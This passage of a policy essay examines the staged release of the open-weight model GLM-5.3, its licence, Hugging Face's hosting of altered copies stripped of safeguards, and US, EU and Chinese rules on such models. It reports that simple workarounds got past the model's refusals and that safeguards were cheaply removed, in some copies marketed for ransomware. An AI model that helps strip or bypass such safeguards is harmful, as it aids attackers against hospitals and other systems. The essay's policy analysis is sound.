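Z.AI used the first of these controls when it withheld GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that access was to start with a few launch partners and widen in stages, but SiliconANGLE described the model as already available to subscribers of Z.AI's coding service. If so, the delay limited private copying and modification of the model more than its use.

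The weights came out 11 to 14 days later. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* as 28 August. The model's official Hugging Face record shows that Z.AI created the page on 25 August, but a page can be private at first.

Very little is known about what changed during the delay. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" and lists test scores, but it doesn't describe any safeguards or results from the partners' testing. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Anthropic's tests in September showed that the published model refused most direct requests but that simple workarounds got past its safeguards. Nobody has published the same measurements from before the delay. Comparing refusal rates from 14 August and the day of release would have settled the question.

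The plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users did not extend to the downloadable model. The official record shows no access restriction on the files, so anyone could download the whole model without identifying themselves. Axios reported that Z.AI conceded at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

Two weeks also gave defenders little time. Suppose the partners found an old flaw on the first day, a fix was ready at once, and half of the remaining unpatched systems installed it every 30 days. About 72% of systems would still have lacked the fix when the weights were released. Even if half of the unpatched systems had installed it every week, 25% would still have lacked it.

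Government testers needed longer than that. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after that model was announced. This was too late to affect the release, though the assessment could still inform defenders. Earlier testing is possible, since the British and American institutes published their results for Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due.

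The delay may matter most as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters it showed that Chinese practice in managing the risks of open weights was "becoming more sophisticated". Z.AI also doesn't seem to have lost its audience by waiting, since the model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Withholding the weights altogether would have stopped far more, but only temporarily. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so even if Z.AI had never released its weights, the public would have waited a little over two months longer for this level of skill, or less if another developer had released a comparable model first.

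### What a licence can do

Reports of GLM-5.3's licence conflict partly because Z.AI released two models with similar names. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the MIT licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. The full GLM-5.3, which did so well at building exploits, has 753 billion. Its official record lists the licence as "other", under the name "glm-5.3", so the model is not under the MIT licence.

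The difference affects only a few companies. According to noze, the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word and lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model. It adds one condition, for companies that let others run or retrain the model with real control over it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers.

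That clause could make Amazon, Google or Microsoft add safeguards before they offer GLM-5.3 to their cloud customers. Smaller hosts have no such duty, even if they serve thousands of people. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.AI a say over the largest companies that could compete with it to host the model.

Someone who ignores a licence faces, at worst, a lawsuit. The developer has to find the person, persuade a court that the licence binds them, and enforce the judgment, possibly abroad. Whether a court would be persuaded is uncertain, because copyright protects works by human authors and courts have yet to settle whether it covers model weights, which a computer calculates in training. A claim for breach of licence is unlikely to deter an extortionist who already risks prison. The Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models suggests that it may not deter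 a state either.

A licence is easier to enforce when a third party acts on it. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices about intellectual property, and an uploader who objects can file a counter-notification. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. If Z.AI's licence forbade the removal of safeguards, the company could send such notices against altered copies without suing anyone. But the licence expressly allows people to retrain the model and distribute the result, so Z.AI gave up that option. Such a ban would also have put a security firm in breach if it modified the model for authorised testing.

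### Altered copies on Hugging Face

Most people who want a model without its safeguards download a copy that someone else has altered. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the news site Transformer on 11 November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 under one such label in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

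These figures show rapid growth, but they are a poor measure of danger. They include models of every size, many far too weak to build an exploit. Uploaders also publish the same model in different compressed sizes, each on its own page. The unaltered GLM-5.3 had 37 compressed versions listed on its model card. But a search for labels misses every altered model whose uploader didn't use one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) took a broader approach and collected 8,608 model pages to trace how people alter and redistribute models. None of these counts shows who downloaded the models or why.

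Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or close the uploader's account. It also requires uploaders to reduce certain risks in advance, but the passage ConductAtlas quotes covers child sexual abuse and pro-terror material and doesn't mention cyberattacks.

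The word "designed" is open to interpretation. A model that no longer refuses will answer a novelist, a penetration tester and a thief alike, so removing its safeguards doesn't prove that anyone designed it for attacks, but advertising it for attacks does. In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber work, the only such removal that Stokel-Walker reports. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it by producing ransomware. Several other altered models from the removed model's uploader also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

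Hugging Face may act only on what people report. Its help page, *Moderation*, tells users to report a model with a button that opens a public discussion, which also warns the uploader. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes an earlier case in which the company removed some, but not all, of the models that journalists had flagged. If enforcement depends on reports and on how a model is advertised, an uploader can avoid it by writing a blander description of the same weights.

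GitHub, where programmers share code, allows exploits and other dual-use security material. It assumes that people post them in good faith, and restricts a specific item only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack in progress. This means GitHub doesn't have to guess an uploader's purpose. The rule suits exploits better than models, because someone can trace an exploit to the attacks that use it, while victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran.

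Experts disagree about whether the platform should host such models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the resulting models to everyone. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Woodward also considers unrestricted models useful to professionals who investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doesn't think the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who researches how models refuse, wants a middle course that would let people study and customise models without removing almost every restriction.

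Stricter platform rules would mainly stop casual users. Altered copies would move to other sites, and people would keep those they had already downloaded. Stopping casual users would still help, since novices gain the most from a ready-made copy and are the least able to make their own. Removing models advertised for attacks, the clearest cases, would also do little harm to legitimate research. Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more American open models, has since arranged to buy Hugging Face, so Nvidia would have to approve any stricter policy.

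### The US order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Much of it concerns defence. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, list stronger protection for federal systems and critical infrastructure, a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and wider access to AI defence tools for state and local authorities.

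The executive order's section on new models is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models for advanced cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

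Coverage depends on a model's capabilities, so an open-weight model could presumably qualify as easily as a hosted one. The review would be more valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can still change the weights or cancel the release at that stage. But Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* finds that the order offers incentives to take part and sets no mandatory barrier to release. A developer can decline the review, and Z.AI would have obvious reasons not to give the NSA an unreleased model. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic would also do little after publication, because US export rules generally don't cover published information.

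The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Criminal law already covers these acts, whichever model the attacker used and whether or not its safeguards were intact. As with other cybercrime, the law is hard to enforce because investigators have to identify the attacker and then arrest them.

Some states go further. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Z.AI's models probably used far fewer.

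### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these duties lists cyber offence as one of four risks to assess in every case.

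A very skilled model can stay below the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per active parameter per token, where active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At that size, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the threshold. Yet Vonk reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, which seems the better test for cyber risk.

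Someone who changes a model can take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Removing safeguards takes far less computation than this. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, a third of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost about $4.6 million. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on altering GLM-5.3 is roughly a thousandth of that. The guideline suits its main purpose of sparing small firms that adapt a model to their own work. But it measures the size of a change rather than its effect on safety, so it doesn't cover the removal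 of safeguards, which is one of the cheapest and most consequential changes anyone can make to a model.

A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would cover thousands of people who modify models harmlessly, and anonymous uploaders would ignore it. The Act therefore leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, who has to assess the risks of the model's use. Safeguard removal is so predictable that a serious assessment would have to include it.

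Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, a few weeks before Z.AI published GLM-5.3. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end a hosted model's use in Europe within hours, but for an open-weight model it could only remove the official download.

### What Chinese rules address

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers have to control what their models generate, and some have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that finds a user breaking the law must act, for example by suspending the account, and must keep records and report the violation. These rules cover Z.AI's hosted service in China, but not a copy of its model that someone runs on a private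 machine in Lyon, because Z.AI isn't providing a service there.

China regulates hacking tools separately, under 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities that forbid people to publish programs made specifically for exploiting flaws to endanger networks. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into that description, although an altered copy advertised for attacks might fit. The same rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Foreign critics worry that this gives the Chinese state early knowledge of unfixed flaws. If they are right, that is a reason to be cautious about who learns of the flaws that Chinese models find.

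None of these rules required Z.AI to wait two weeks. The delay appears to have been the company's own choice, so the next Chinese developer can choose not to wait.

### Who would pay for the hospital's losses

Suppose an attacker uses an altered open-weight model to shut down the hospital in the invented example. The attacker is liable but unidentified, and the person who altered the model is known only by a username. The developer can be identified, but it released a model with working refusals, and the harm occurred only after one person removed them and another used the altered model in an attack. A court would have to decide whether those actions were so foreseeable that the developer was still liable to the hospital. The licence's disclaimer of liability wouldn't settle the question, because it binds people who accept the licence, and the hospital never did.

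The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. This covers modifiers more readily than the AI Act does, because it doesn't depend on how much computing power they used. But the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, which includes most altered models. They also compensate only individuals, so an injured patient might have a claim but the hospital would not. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult when it did what its modifier intended.

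Criminal law may be more useful against the worst uploaders. A 2013 EU directive makes it an offence to distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computer systems, if the distributor intends that use. Advertising an altered model for ransomware would be strong evidence of both the model's purpose and the distributor's intent, though a court would also have to accept that model weights count as a program.

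### Proposals for release, hosting and patching

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want shared release standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They point out that OpenAI ran its worst-case test of gpt-oss against its own criteria and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

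A worst-case test before release is the most sensible of these requirements, but it needs a limit to compare the result with. If each release may exceed what is already public by 10%, the permitted level would more than double after eight releases. A fixed limit, such as the ability to take over a defended network unaided, avoids this. It would need regular review, because a skill that is dangerous this year may add little risk once defenders have adapted.

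The hardest objection is that an American threshold would bind only American developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Attackers would download one of those models instead, and American firms that want open weights would have to rely on them too. A threshold would therefore do much more if the United States and China both adopted it. China has some reason to want one, because attackers could use the same models against its own hospitals.

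Staged access requires less of developers. They would offer a model to vetted defenders first and publish the weights later, as Z.AI did, but with a longer delay. If a fix took 60 days to develop and half of the remaining unpatched systems installed it in each 30-day period after that, a delay of 90 days would leave 50% of systems exposed, and one of 150 days would leave 12.5%. But the developer would lose several months of sales and attention, and a single developer will hesitate to accept that while competitors publish immediately.

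Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might release some weights only to verified users. A bank or a hospital could still run the model privately on its own machines, but a single leak would make the weights public. If 200 organisations held copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 87%. Such a scheme might delay wide access to a model but would be unlikely to prevent it.

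Both kinds of restriction give more power to whoever decides. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by Newsroom America, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The June 2026 shutdown, when one government order cut off vetted defenders around the world, lends that argument some support.

Critics also suspect the motives of those who call for limits. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that the makers of proprietary models are trying to hinder their competitors. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and Z.AI has one too. But such motives are a good reason to let a body with nothing to sell, such as AISI or CAISI, set the tests and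 judge the results.

Duties on hosting companies have received less attention than they deserve. The largest models need rented hardware, and the FBI found that many attackers send their requests to outside providers. A host could screen requests, keep records and check the identity of customers who want the screening lifted. The model's developer would not need to cooperate. A duty would have to cover every host in a country, or customers would move to the least strict one. It would have all the problems of hosted safeguards, including wrongly blocking defenders, but those defenders could still run a private copy. Attackers could also run a private copy or use a host abroad, though either option would be more expensive, slower or less secret.

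Some people would rather focus on defence. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals can benefit from private AI agents at many stages of an attack, and that policy must do more than deny attackers the best models. Spending on patching helps protect against attacks that use any model, regardless of who made it or whether its safeguards have been removed, and doesn't require an agreement with China. It can also reduce exposure more than a longer capability lag would, because exposure depends more on how quickly people install fixes.

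Public money should go to patching first, because volunteers and hospitals can't pay for the work themselves. The other measures can continue alongside it, since a pre-release test or a rule for hosts uses little of the same money. A grant that let a hospital service its scanner every month instead of twice a year would protect it from most attacks on published flaws. For equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes, the grant would have to pay for a replacement, or at least for disconnecting the equipment from the rest of the network.
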